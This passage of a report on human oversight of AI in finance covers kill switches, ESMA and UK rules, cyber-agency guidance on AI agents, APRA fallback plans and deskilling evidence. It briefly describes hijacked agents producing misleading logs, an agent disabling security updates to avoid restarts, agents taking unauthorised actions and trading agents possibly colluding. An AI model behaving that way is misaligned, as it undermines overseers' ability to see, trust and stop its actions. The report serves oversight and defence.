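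Each year the firm must assess its algorithms, governance, continuity arrangements and legal compliance. The risk management function writes the assessment report, internal audit checks it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. It must also test whether its systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months, a test that might have exposed Knight's lagging screen.

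An annual review can still overlook how a system might fail. Knight's compliance department had assessed its controls under the American rule, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that the rule required a statement that the controls did comply. A more useful assessment would start with a failure, such as a router sending a million unintended orders, and work out who would stop it and how long that would take.

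The cybersecurity rules require firms to identify everyone with critical access to their IT systems, limit their number and keep their access traceable. Firms must simulate cyberattacks every year through penetration tests and vulnerability scans, and must promptly tell their supervisor about material breaches. These rules also protect the stop control, since an intruder who could use it might take the firm out of the market. An intruder who could raise the limits or turn off the alerts might keep a faulty system running. But if only one employee has access, the firm can't stop its system when that employee is away. The regulation's preamble calls for less dependence on any single person or unit, which in practice means giving access to a small group with someone always on duty.

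### Applying the rules to AI

Neither MiFID II nor the 2017 regulation mentions AI. In a non-binding briefing of 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) explained how national supervisors should apply the existing rules to it. ESMA notes that the AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so for now the oversight requirements come mainly from the trading rules.

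A firm can't avoid the rules for automated trading by having a trader approve each order. ESMA still counts the activity as algorithmic trading if a computer chose the price, timing or another detail of the order. The European Commission takes a similar view of CV tools that leave the final decision to a recruiter.

Supervisors should check how firms account for their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA suggests that they consider retesting after retraining a model, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Some firms use AI to produce a trading signal that a conventional algorithm then acts on, often without human intervention. ESMA expects them to consider the risks of such signals when setting the controls that block bad orders. This is sensible because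 a cap on order size works even if nobody can explain the signal.

Other parts of the briefing address failures much like Knight's, although ESMA was responding to more recent problems, including a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. ESMA says firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to prevent loops. Traders must not be able to get around the strictest limits by changing them or splitting an order. ESMA does not accept an IT department as the independent monitor, because IT staff lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

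A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend or end the algorithm's trading without the supplier's consent. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a guide to the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, advises firms to ensure their contracts give them enough access and control. A bank whose trading model runs on an AI company's servers should therefore be able to cut the connection at its own end.

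The UK applies its own version of the EU regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms, and its findings cover algorithms in general, not only AI. All ten had adequate controls for blocking bad orders. The weaknesses had more to do with people. Some compliance teams knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it properly, and some firms had not recorded who was approved to operate an algorithm or who was responsible for a control. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a later reply to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had used attestations, or formal assurances, with two of the firms to make sure they made progress.

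Knowledge may be the hardest of the five conditions to meet with AI. Knight's engineers could in principle have found the fault by reading the code on the eighth server. When a neural network starts trading badly, there may be no faulty line of code to find, and diagnosis could take days. That strengthens the case for stopping the system before investigating.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping a trading system can also be expensive, and the alarm that prompts it may turn out to be false. Suppose a firm has bought €10 million of shares, and its algorithm is halfway through selling futures to protect against a fall in the market. If an employee cancels all the orders, the firm keeps the shares but has only half the protection. If the firm normally stands ready to buy from and sell to other traders, prices can jump when it suddenly stops.

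The European Commission's regulation deals with this through the continuity plan, which must include a policy on using the kill function, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, and another way to manage outstanding orders and positions. In the example, a trader might finish selling the futures by phone. The firm must be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions. It must also test the arrangements every year and train staff in them.

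Testing also needs care. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery exercise with test data. On Monday morning one of its desks was still using the data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and ten months later one of them did.

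A narrow stop usually does less damage than a broad one. ESMA describes responses to an alert that range from stopping one algorithm in a single instrument or market to withdrawing from the market or using the kill function. Knight as a whole accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, but its router accounted for only about 1% or slightly more, so disconnecting the router alone would have been much less disruptive than stopping the whole firm. Leaving the router on was clearly worse for the market than disconnecting it would have been. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

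Firms can work out in advance how sure staff should be before they stop a system. Suppose a false stop costs $1 million in lost business, a real fault costs $10.2 million a minute, and one more minute of checking would settle which it is. If p is the probability that the fault is real, stopping at once is cheaper on average when:

p × 10.2 > (1 − p) × 1

This holds when p is above about 9%, so staff should stop the system even if they think the alarm is probably false. If a false stop cost $10 million, the threshold would be about 50%. Nobody can do this calculation calmly while the orders are going out, so the firm should do it beforehand and put the result in its policy on the kill function. It should also say that it won't punish an employee who follows the policy and turns out to be wrong.

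Such a policy covers one firm's faulty system, but many firms' AI agents could also react in the same way to the same news. Together they could drive prices down even if each stayed within its own limits, and if every firm then withdrew its agent, few buyers would be left. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub to learn which features of agents could cause herding. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said in June 2026 that firms were still using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Jakubowski's (2026) *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* reports that her colleague Jonathan Hall warned in November that trading agents might also collude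 and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

The Bank is considering controls that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Halting everyone together would keep firms from rushing to sell before each other, but it would also block investors who have good reason to sell, such as a fund that must repay its customers that afternoon. A short pause with a fixed end would do them less harm than an open-ended shutdown. However, the selling may start again if the faulty agents are still connected when trading resumes.

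## UK financial authorities on AI and cybersecurity

Knight Capital's alerts went unread and its monitoring screen lagged because of the firm's own mistakes, not an attack. An intruder could create the same conditions on purpose, so human oversight depends on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity work also increasingly needs human oversight, because security teams now use AI to find weaknesses and respond to attacks, and someone has to check what it does.

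### What the authorities published

On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to regulated firms and financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems. The three authorities judge that current models can already do more in cyber operations than a skilled practitioner could, and can do it faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost.

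The authorities want boards to understand this risk and take it into account when they invest. Firms should find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) faster, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, limit what an attacker could reach, and recover quickly from disruption. They should also "consider adopting" automated and AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. The statement does not specify who should approve what those defences do, though the authorities ask firms to limit the operational risks of fixing flaws faster.

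The authorities say in a footnote that they do not intend to introduce new expectations. The statement still matters to firms because it rests on operational resilience rules that already bind them. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes the statement as a clear signal of how the regulator expects firms to apply those rules. If a bank ignored the statement and then lost its payment service for two days, its supervisor could reasonably ask why it had not prepared.

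The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review published on 2 September 2026, summarises what firms told the regulator about using and testing frontier AI for cyber resilience. The FCA published it mainly to help small and medium-sized firms learn from others, and it creates no rules, guidance or expectations. Firms reported that human oversight remains critical. They also found that the value of frontier AI depended less on the model than on its "harness", the tools, controls and people around it. The FCA gives no figures on how often specialists corrected the AI or missed its errors, so the review is better evidence of what firms do and believe than of how well their oversight works.

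The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, and it can accept or reject his recommendations. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) writes that a firm will need to do more than say that a person remains in the loop. It must be clear about what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how the firm records their challenges and how they escalate a problem. In cybersecurity, the firm must know which decisions it can automate, which require human approval, and which require "active human judgement" because of their effect on operations or customers.

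Mills expects the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable, to work well while AI only recommends actions. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a person to authorise, and harder still when the person only monitors the AI. The operational resilience rules face difficulties sooner, because many firms depend on the same few AI providers even for simple tools. A bank could oversee its own AI well and still lose a service when a shared provider fails. Mills therefore recommends that the authorities consider a joint plan for AI incidents that affect several firms, with agreed roles and rehearsals.

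Firmer requirements may follow. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, reports that the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority will consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected a publication on good and poor practice before the end of 2026.

### When an intruder changes what the overseer sees

The most detailed advice on protecting oversight comes from cybersecurity agencies. In May 2026 Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance on AI agents, which it wrote with its counterparts in the UK, the US, Canada and New Zealand.

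In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's powers, including approving payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action with valid permission. Janssen argues that a tamper-proof log can still fail as evidence of oversight, and in this scenario an authentic log would mislead its reader.

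An intruder can interfere with oversight at several points:

| What the intruder corrupts | What the overseer sees | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A sensible recommendation based on false information | Checks on incoming data, and comparison with an independent source |
| Outputs | A report that does not match what the system did | Separate monitoring that compares the agent's reports with system logs |
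| Logs | A record with missing or false entries | Logs that agents cannot change, and human approval for any deletion |
| Access rights | Apparently authorised actions by a trusted agent | A separate identity for each agent, with the least access it needs |

If each agent has its own identity, investigators can tell its actions from those of another agent or an employee, and the organisation can cut it off without stopping the rest. Giving each agent only the access it needs limits the damage even if nobody notices the intrusion. If the purchasing agent had only been able to prepare payments, the attacker could not have used it to approve one.

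The agencies also want the people who design or run a system, never the agent itself, to decide when human approval is needed. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled a bank's payment agent could get a fraudulent payment past human review just by making the agent treat it as routine.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for agents' activity and, where possible, logs that nobody can alter. An organisation should always be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model as well as stopping the program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls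 for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also recommends credentials that expire quickly. These measures work against both faulty and hijacked agents, which is useful because an overseer may not know at first which they are facing.

The overseer's account also needs protection. An intruder who took it over could approve an action, and the record would show that a competent person with the right authority had approved it. A bank should secure the approval system as carefully as the payment system, and confirm the most serious decisions through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a known number. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval.

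### Less time to decide

*When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, finds that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for sophisticated attacks. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* notes that frontier AI has planned and carried out cyber exploits by itself in testing environments. It warns that faster attacks could affect the whole financial system, because many firms rely on the same suppliers and software.

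In June 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which the authorities work with the industry, published guidance on fixing security flaws before attackers use them. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), firms may have to cut the time this takes from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. If a bank's committee for approving system changes meets every Thursday, a fix waits three and a half days on average for approval. That delay was tolerable when the bank had a month, but it could now use up all the time available.

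CMORG recommends that firms agree emergency routes for fixes in advance and use other protections when they cannot install a fix immediately. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reports that CMORG also wants firms' risk appetite to explicitly support rapid decisions, including the trade-off between security and keeping a service available. Without that support, taking a service down to install an urgent fix could look like a personal failure by the engineer on duty.

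Finding flaws faster helps little if the firm cannot check and fix them. Suppose an AI tool reports 400 possible flaws a week and specialists spend half an hour checking each, which takes 200 hours, or more than five full-time employees. If they reject 300 reports and the engineers can fix 60 of the remaining 100 flaws, the backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 520 after three months. Hiring more specialists would confirm the flaws sooner but leave the backlog just as large. The FCA's review describes the same problem without figures. Even after experts had discounted a substantial share of the AI's findings, the genuine ones could put considerable pressure on the teams that had to fix them.

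Deciding which flaws to fix first has also become harder. Firms told the FCA that frontier models can combine several lower-rated flaws to get into a system. A bank that asks people to examine only flaws rated "severe" could miss such a combination. Several firms said they increasingly consider the disruption an attack could cause, instead of looking at each flaw's rating in isolation.

### Overseeing the AI that looks for flaws

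Firms told the FCA that, without enough context and expert checking, models can produce long lists of flaws that are technically possible but hard to confirm or act on. The FCA suggests that firms ask who is responsible for decisions about using this AI, whether there is a way to escalate important findings, and whether people with cyber, technology and business experience assess the results. Business experience matters because a security specialist can confirm that a server has a flaw without knowing that the server runs a large payroll.

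Like the breast screening readers in the eye-tracking study, security specialists may find it easier to dismiss the tool's false alarms than to notice flaws it missed, because those flaws are not on its list of findings. The FCA does not discuss this limit of specialist review. The bank should therefore keep testing its systems by other means. It could also run known-error tests, planting flaws in a test system to see whether the tool finds them and adding false findings to the list to see whether the specialists reject them.

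The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article published the same day as the FCA's review, describes how to build controls into the harness. It draws on discussions with firms and sets no supervisory expectations. A firm can restrict who uses the model, isolate it from other networks, require approval for certain actions, and have people check its findings at set points. In some systems, several specialised agents compare results before an engineer sees them, so less time is spent on low-value findings. But agents built on the same model may share its mistakes, so their agreement should not replace human review.

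To be useful, the model needs information about the bank's systems, such as source code and security architecture. That information would also be valuable to an attacker who broke into the model or its harness. CMORG advises firms to govern AI as if it had privileged access, the kind they normally give only to trusted administrators. Firms can also keep the model away from their most sensitive code and business areas, but it may then miss flaws there.

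Firms face a similar choice about how close to place the model to live systems. Placing it closer may find problems sooner but could also disrupt a service, so firms are trying it on isolated copies. This is safer, provided the copy matches the live system. A copy based on Knight's seven correctly updated servers would not have revealed the old code on the eighth.

### A severe flaw at ten past two

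Suppose a bank's AI security tool finds a severe flaw in a payment server at 02:10 and proposes isolating the server, which means cutting its connections to other systems. Isolation would keep an attacker out but would also stop every payment that passes through the server. The bank could divide the decisions like this:

| Action | Who or what decides | What the bank settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
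| Save the evidence, watch the server more closely and alert the duty manager | Automatic | Where the logs go and who is on duty |
| Close connections that payments do not need | Automatic | A tested list of those connections |
| Isolate the server when there is no sign of an intruder | Duty manager | The manager's authority, a deputy, and how long payments may stop |
| Isolate the server when there are clear signs of an attack | Automatic, under a fixed rule | What counts as a clear sign, and how to hold unfinished payments safely |
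| Stop the whole payment service, or keep it running despite an attack | Head of payments | The board's risk appetite and a way to reach the head of payments at night |
| Reconnect the server | Duty manager | The checks the server must pass |

In Mills's terms, the duty manager's decision to isolate the server is an approval, because the tool has proposed a specific action. Stopping the whole service requires active judgement, because the head of payments has to compare several bad options and may need to consult other banks.

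At 02:20 the duty manager answers the alert and asks an engineer to check the finding. By 02:35 the engineer has confirmed the flaw, found no sign of an intruder, and worked out that a fix will take 90 minutes to install and test. Under the UK's resilience rules, the bank has already set an impact tolerance of four hours, the longest that payments can stop before customers suffer intolerable harm. The manager isolates the server at once, so it should be back shortly after four, before the next large batch of wages is due at six. Waiting for the security team's meeting at nine would leave the flaw open for nearly seven hours and then interrupt payments at a busy time.

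The engineer's check and the manager's knowledge of the wage run both improved this decision, because the tool's alert contained neither.

If the manager does not answer within a few minutes, the alert should go to the deputy. If the deputy does not answer either, the server could keep running with fewer connections and closer monitoring, and the fixed rule would still isolate it if signs of an attack appeared. Another bank might prefer to isolate the server after half an hour without a reply. Either choice is defensible, but the bank should decide before an incident occurs.

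A rough calculation shows why the bank should distinguish between a flaw and an attack. Suppose an unnecessary isolation costs £60,000 even if the manager soon reverses it, because staff have to trace interrupted payments. Half of the tool's proposals turn out to be unnecessary, and a successful attack would cost £6 million. Waiting 20 minutes for a person then saves £30,000 on average, and is worthwhile when:

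chance of a successful attack in those 20 minutes × £6 million < £30,000

This holds when the chance is below 0.5%. The chance is probably much lower for a flaw that the bank has only just found, with no sign of an intruder. If the server has started sending data to an unknown destination, the chance is much higher and the bank should not wait. The bank should therefore isolate a server automatically only when there is evidence of an attack, however severe the flaw.

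### Automatic defence or human approval

The main argument for automatic defence is speed. Mills expects AI agents to carry out attacks at machine speed and concludes that defence "will have to be automated to match". If an attack takes five minutes, a manager who needs ten minutes to wake up and log in cannot stop it. A bank that required approval for every defensive step would always act too late against the fastest attacks.

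But automatic defences can also do serious damage. An attacker who knew what triggered isolation might provoke it deliberately to make the bank take its own payments offline. An AI agent can also pursue its goal in a way nobody intended. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A defensive agent told to minimise risk might isolate far too much.

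The agencies recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. They also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would hardly include isolating a payment server. This advice is hard to reconcile with the financial authorities' suggestion, made in the same month, that firms consider AI-enabled defences. A bank can follow both if the AI detects the problem and proposes a response, while a simple rule that people have written and tested carries out the isolation. The rule should also require evidence from a source other than the AI, such as a separate network monitor, because otherwise the AI would still be making the decision in practice.

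The firms' reports to the FCA support human judgement mostly for slower work, in which specialists confirm findings, judge whether they matter to the firm and decide what to fix first. This work takes hours or days, and an error could leave a serious flaw open for weeks. The reports do not show that a person should approve each step of the response to an attack in progress. CMORG similarly recommends human oversight when AI supports security analysts, but encourages firms to explore automating the initial response and containment.

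The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run autonomous agents during office hours at first, when more people can watch them, and extend their use to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. For defence, this means automation would come last at the times when it would help most. At night during the first few months, the bank could let the tool propose actions but not take them, and compare its proposals with the duty managers' decisions. It could then automate the steps on which the tool had a good record. Before doing so, it would have to check that the managers had examined the proposals, because tired managers who agreed with everything would make any tool look reliable.

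The security tool may also fail when the bank needs it. Mills quotes the G7's cyber experts, who warn that a serious cyber incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions. If the bank's tool runs on that provider's model, it could stop working during the incident. The duty team therefore needs to practise finding and isolating a compromised server without the tool.

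## Australia's prudential regulator: fallback, shutdown authority and business continuity

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation (pension) funds. On 30 April 2026 it wrote to all of them about AI. APRA expects firms to have a fallback wherever AI supports a critical service. For example, a bank's security team that practises without its AI tool has a fallback for one kind of emergency.

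### What APRA found

In late 2025 APRA (2026) reviewed how a group of large banks, insurers and trustees were using AI. All of them were adopting it, and many were trying or introducing it for work such as sorting insurance claims and processing loan applications. Boards were keen on the benefits, but many directors did not yet know enough to challenge management on the risks. They relied too heavily on presentations and summaries from suppliers, who have little reason to dwell on how unpredictably a model might behave or how that would affect critical operations. Boards did not examine these risks closely enough.

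Firms mostly checked their AI at a single point in time or by sampling, which suits software that doesn't change. Few monitored it continuously for bias or declining performance. Sampling can work if a firm repeats it often enough, as in the daily check of a bank's smaller payments, but an annual sample could miss a fault for most of a year. Many internal audit and risk teams also lacked the skills and tools to assess AI.

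Some firms depended heavily on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace or leave a critical one. Contracts often barely covered audit rights, model updates or notifying the firm of incidents. Staff also used AI tools that their firms had not approved, which firms tried to prevent mainly through written policies and later checks rather than technical blocks. Unapproved tools also undermine continuity planning, because firms can't plan for the loss of tools they don't know about.

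In its letter, APRA asks firms to keep an inventory of AI uses, assign an owner to each system throughout its life, and involve people in high-risk decisions. Where AI supports critical operations, firms need credible fallback processes. They also need realistic ways to replace or leave critical AI suppliers.

The letter is much vaguer than Article 14 of the EU AI Act because it does not define a high-risk decision or describe what the person should do. An insurer might decide, for example, that its AI can sort claims but only a person can refuse one. The findings are also hard to measure because APRA uses words such as "few" and "many" without giving figures. But they still seem current. In November 2026 APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*).

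### The standards behind the letter

The letter is guidance, and Australia has no AI law that would make it binding. The government decided in December 2025 not to legislate mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, according to the law firm Thomsons. APRA can still enforce much of the letter through two standards that already bind the firms it supervises.

APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) requires a firm to identify its critical operations and keep them within set tolerance levels through severe disruptions. An insurer must treat claims processing as a critical operation unless it can justify doing otherwise. APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2019) requires a firm to maintain security that matches the threats it faces, including for systems that suppliers manage.

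| What the letter asks for | The binding rule behind it |
|---|---|
| Credible fallback | CPS 230: a continuity plan for critical operations, with an exercise every year |
| Ways to replace or leave a supplier | CPS 230: a check on concentration before signing, and the ability to make an orderly exit |
| Boards that can challenge management | CPS 230: the board approves the plan and tolerance levels, and reviews test results |
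| Protection against attacks on AI | CPS 234: security controls that independent specialists test, and response plans that the firm tests every year |
| Human involvement in high-risk decisions | No specific rule, only CPS 230's general duty to have effective internal controls |

Human involvement therefore has the weakest legal support of the five. APRA could more easily act against an insurer with no continuity plan than against one whose reviewers approve everything, unless APRA could show that the human review was a control that had failed.

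If a firm's operational risk management has material weaknesses, CPS 230 lets APRA order an independent review, require a programme of repairs, impose licence conditions or make the firm hold more capital. APRA's non-binding companion guide, *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), says that a bank or insurer with material weaknesses would generally hold extra capital until it has fixed them, which gives firms a financial reason to pay attention to the fallback plan.

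Courts can also penalise poor security. Wood (2026), in *Regulator warns insurers after $8 million Bendigo Bank cyber penalty*, reports a Federal Court order against the bank in November. Thomsons argues that the regulators' warnings will matter in future cases because a firm that has received them would struggle to argue that an AI-related attack was unforeseeable.

Australian privacy law adds a disclosure duty on 10 December 2026. Organisations must describe in their privacy policies any decisions that software makes, or "substantially and directly" supports, if those decisions could significantly affect someone. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this duty applies even when a person genuinely makes the final decision. But it requires only disclosure, so a customer learns that software helps to decide claims and gains no right to have anyone review their own claim.

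### Who may switch it off

On 27 August 2026 APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates markets and financial services, published *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed*, a paper on frontier AI. The paper summarises nine roundtables the two regulators held in June and July with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations.

The paper's main point is that firms must decide before an incident who can escalate it, who can shut systems down and what to restore first, and must then test those decisions under pressure. If executives would first debate one of these questions during an incident, the paper calls that a priority gap. An appendix lists questions for boards and the evidence that would answer them.

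| Area | What the board should ask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Have we already made the main decisions on escalation, shutdown, recovery and communication, and tested them? | Clear authority, crisis exercises, and signs that AI risk has changed investment or risk appetite |
| Basic cybersecurity | Can we fix critical flaws fast enough and recover from faster attacks? Does anyone oversee our AI security tools? | Tested backups, strong identity controls, monitoring and acceptable repair times |
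| Suppliers | Which suppliers support our critical operations, and what happens if a shared one fails? | Maps of dependencies, tested fallback, and a clear split of duties with suppliers |
| Work with other firms | Are we helping to deal with shared risks, and can we do so lawfully? | Joint exercises, shared intelligence and common plans |

Most of the evidence comes from practical tests. A director can't tell from a 60-page crisis plan whether it works, but learns something useful from a report that the claims team took 50 minutes to find someone willing to stop the AI. For the last row, insurers may break competition law if they share commercially sensitive information, so according to the paper they should seek an exemption first.

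The paper reports participants' views and does not measure how well their plans performed, but their experience supports its main point. At two meetings with superannuation executives in June, which APRA (2026) summarised on 1 September, participants noted that crisis exercises often reveal problems with delegation and communication that documents do not show.

Suppose an insurer's AI sorts incoming claims by urgency, and an employee notices that it has marked several house fires as routine. The stop control works, but the employee thinks only the head of claims may use it, the head of claims assumes the technology team will act, and the technology team is waiting for the supplier. The insurer could avoid this by letting the claims manager on duty stop the AI without further approval, naming a deputy, and setting a trigger for stopping it, such as three badly misjudged claims in an hour.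 The head of claims would decide when to restart it.

Formal authority to stop an AI system is not enough if using it would cause chaos. A manager who knows that staff can sort only a small share of the claims by hand will hesitate to stop the system on a suspicion. A good fallback makes that authority much easier to use.

### When the red-flag tool goes down

Jersey's regulator, the JFSC, gives a scenario in which an outage is easy to overlook. A firm relies on an outside AI service to help interpret new customers' documents. When the service fails, potential red flags no longer appear, but the firm carries on accepting customers as normal.

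The fund administrator that takes on 1,000 investors a year, or about four each working day, could face the same problem. If its tool fails, the analysts see no red flags, just as they would if an investor's documents were in order. Breast screening readers may similarly take the absence of a mark as reassurance.

The administrator must first detect the failure. Its software should display "not checked" and hold the file when the tool returns nothing. The administrator could also send the tool an hourly test file containing a known red flag. If the test passes at 10:00 and fails at 11:00, staff know that something is wrong and roughly when it began. This test also catches a tool that is running but no longer flags problems, which an availability check would miss.

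An analyst then pauses new accounts. The administrator might instead keep opening accounts for individuals with simple documents and hold back trusts and companies with complicated ownership. Most investors can wait a day, so a pause does much less harm than letting in a criminal.

Next, the analysts switch to the manual checklist named in the AI register. If a full check takes three hours and two analysts can each spend six hours a day on checks, they can complete four files a day. That matches the normal daily number of new investors, so this administrator can manage without its tool for as long as the analysts have the time.

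The analyst also escalates the outage to the head of financial crime compliance, who contacts the supplier and considers whether the firm must report it. APRA lists escalation before containment in its guide, but accepts that the stages of managing an incident can overlap. Here the analyst should pause first and telephone afterwards, because another unchecked investor could get through while the analyst waits for permission.

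On Wednesday afternoon the supplier says it has restored the service. The administrator should run its known red-flag files again before relying on the tool, since the repair may have changed how the tool behaves.

Finally, someone rechecks every account the firm opened between the last successful test at 10:00 and the pause, which may be only one account. Without hourly tests, the administrator might not know when the tool last worked and could have to recheck several weeks of files.

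### Two thousand claims and ten people

The fund administrator's fallback works because there are few files. Manual sorting would be much harder for an insurer whose AI sorts 2,000 claims a day. If ten employees could each sort 40 claims a day by hand, they would get through 400, and the backlog would grow by 1,600 a day. After two days it would reach 3,200, which would take the same employees eight days to clear by hand, even if no new claims arrived.

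APRA's CPS 230 requires the insurer to set three limits for each critical operation: how long it would tolerate a disruption, how much data it could lose, and the minimum service it would keep up in the meantime. Suppose the board decides that no claim should wait more than two days to be sorted. If staff take the oldest claims first, and keep helping once the AI returns, the longest wait is:

longest wait = length of outage × (1 − claims sorted by hand each day ÷ claims received each day)

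With ten employees, a two-day outage leads to a longest wait of 2 × (1 − 400 ÷ 2,000), or 1.6 days, which is just within the limit. The insurer reaches the limit if the outage lasts two and a half days. More staff would give it more time:

| Staff | Claims sorted by hand each day | Backlog after two days | Longest outage within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 3,200 | 2.5 days |
| 20 | 800 | 2,400 | 3.3 days |
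| 30 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 5 days |
| 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 10 days |
| 50 | 2,000 | None | No limit |

The first extra employees add surprisingly little time. Growing the team from ten to twenty adds less than a day, while growing it from thirty to forty adds five days.

The backlog of 3,200 claims remains after the AI is restored. If the AI can sort only 2,000 claims a day and the ten employees return to their other jobs, the backlog never shrinks. If the employees keep sorting 400 a day, it takes another eight days to clear. A faster AI might clear it overnight, but the people who assess and pay the claims would then receive several days' work in one morning.

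The minimum service level is a stricter test. If the board had promised to keep sorting at least half of each day's claims, the insurer would need 25 people, and with only ten it would break that promise on the first day. A board that approves both limits without doing this calculation may be promising more than its staff can deliver.

Taking the oldest claims first also serves customers poorly, because it doesn't pick out the urgent ones. A family whose house has burned down could be number 1,900 in the queue. The insurer's fallback could include a simple rule, such as moving a claim to the front if the customer ticks a box for injury or an uninhabitable home. If that picked out 300 claims a day, the ten employees could read all of them and still have time for 100 others. The remaining claims would wait longer, so the board might set one limit for urgent claims and another for the rest.

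APRA asks for a credible fallback but does not require it to match the AI's capacity, so it would not expect the insurer to keep 40 extra people idle in case the AI fails. The insurer could train staff in other departments, arrange help from a contractor, or pay small claims without sorting them, accepting that it will pay a few it should have questioned. CPS 230 allows a firm to obtain the people and technology for its plan from others, as long as the agreements meet the standard's rules on suppliers.

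The insurer should contact APRA before a disruption goes outside tolerance. Under CPS 230, it has up to 72 hours to report an incident after learning that the incident is likely to have a material effect on critical operations, and up to 24 hours once a disruption has gone outside tolerance. With ten employees, the insurer can tell on the first morning that a three-day outage would go outside tolerance.

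### Whether people can still do the work

The calculation assumes that each employee can sort 40 claims a day and sort them well. Someone who last did it by hand three years ago may not manage either. The best evidence on this comes from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. As Sánchez describes, they looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experience to offer more protection, and that every doctor had performed more than 2,000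 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients or the seasons might explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

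| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. However, the trial does not rule out a real decline. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also did not measurably improve these doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline over three years, but they see the same problem there.

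The two studies also measured different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors worked without it on some patients but still used it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may recover any lost skill after they stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that abandons its AI, but less so for an insurer in an outage, whose staff are closer to the Polish situation because they were using the AI until it failed.

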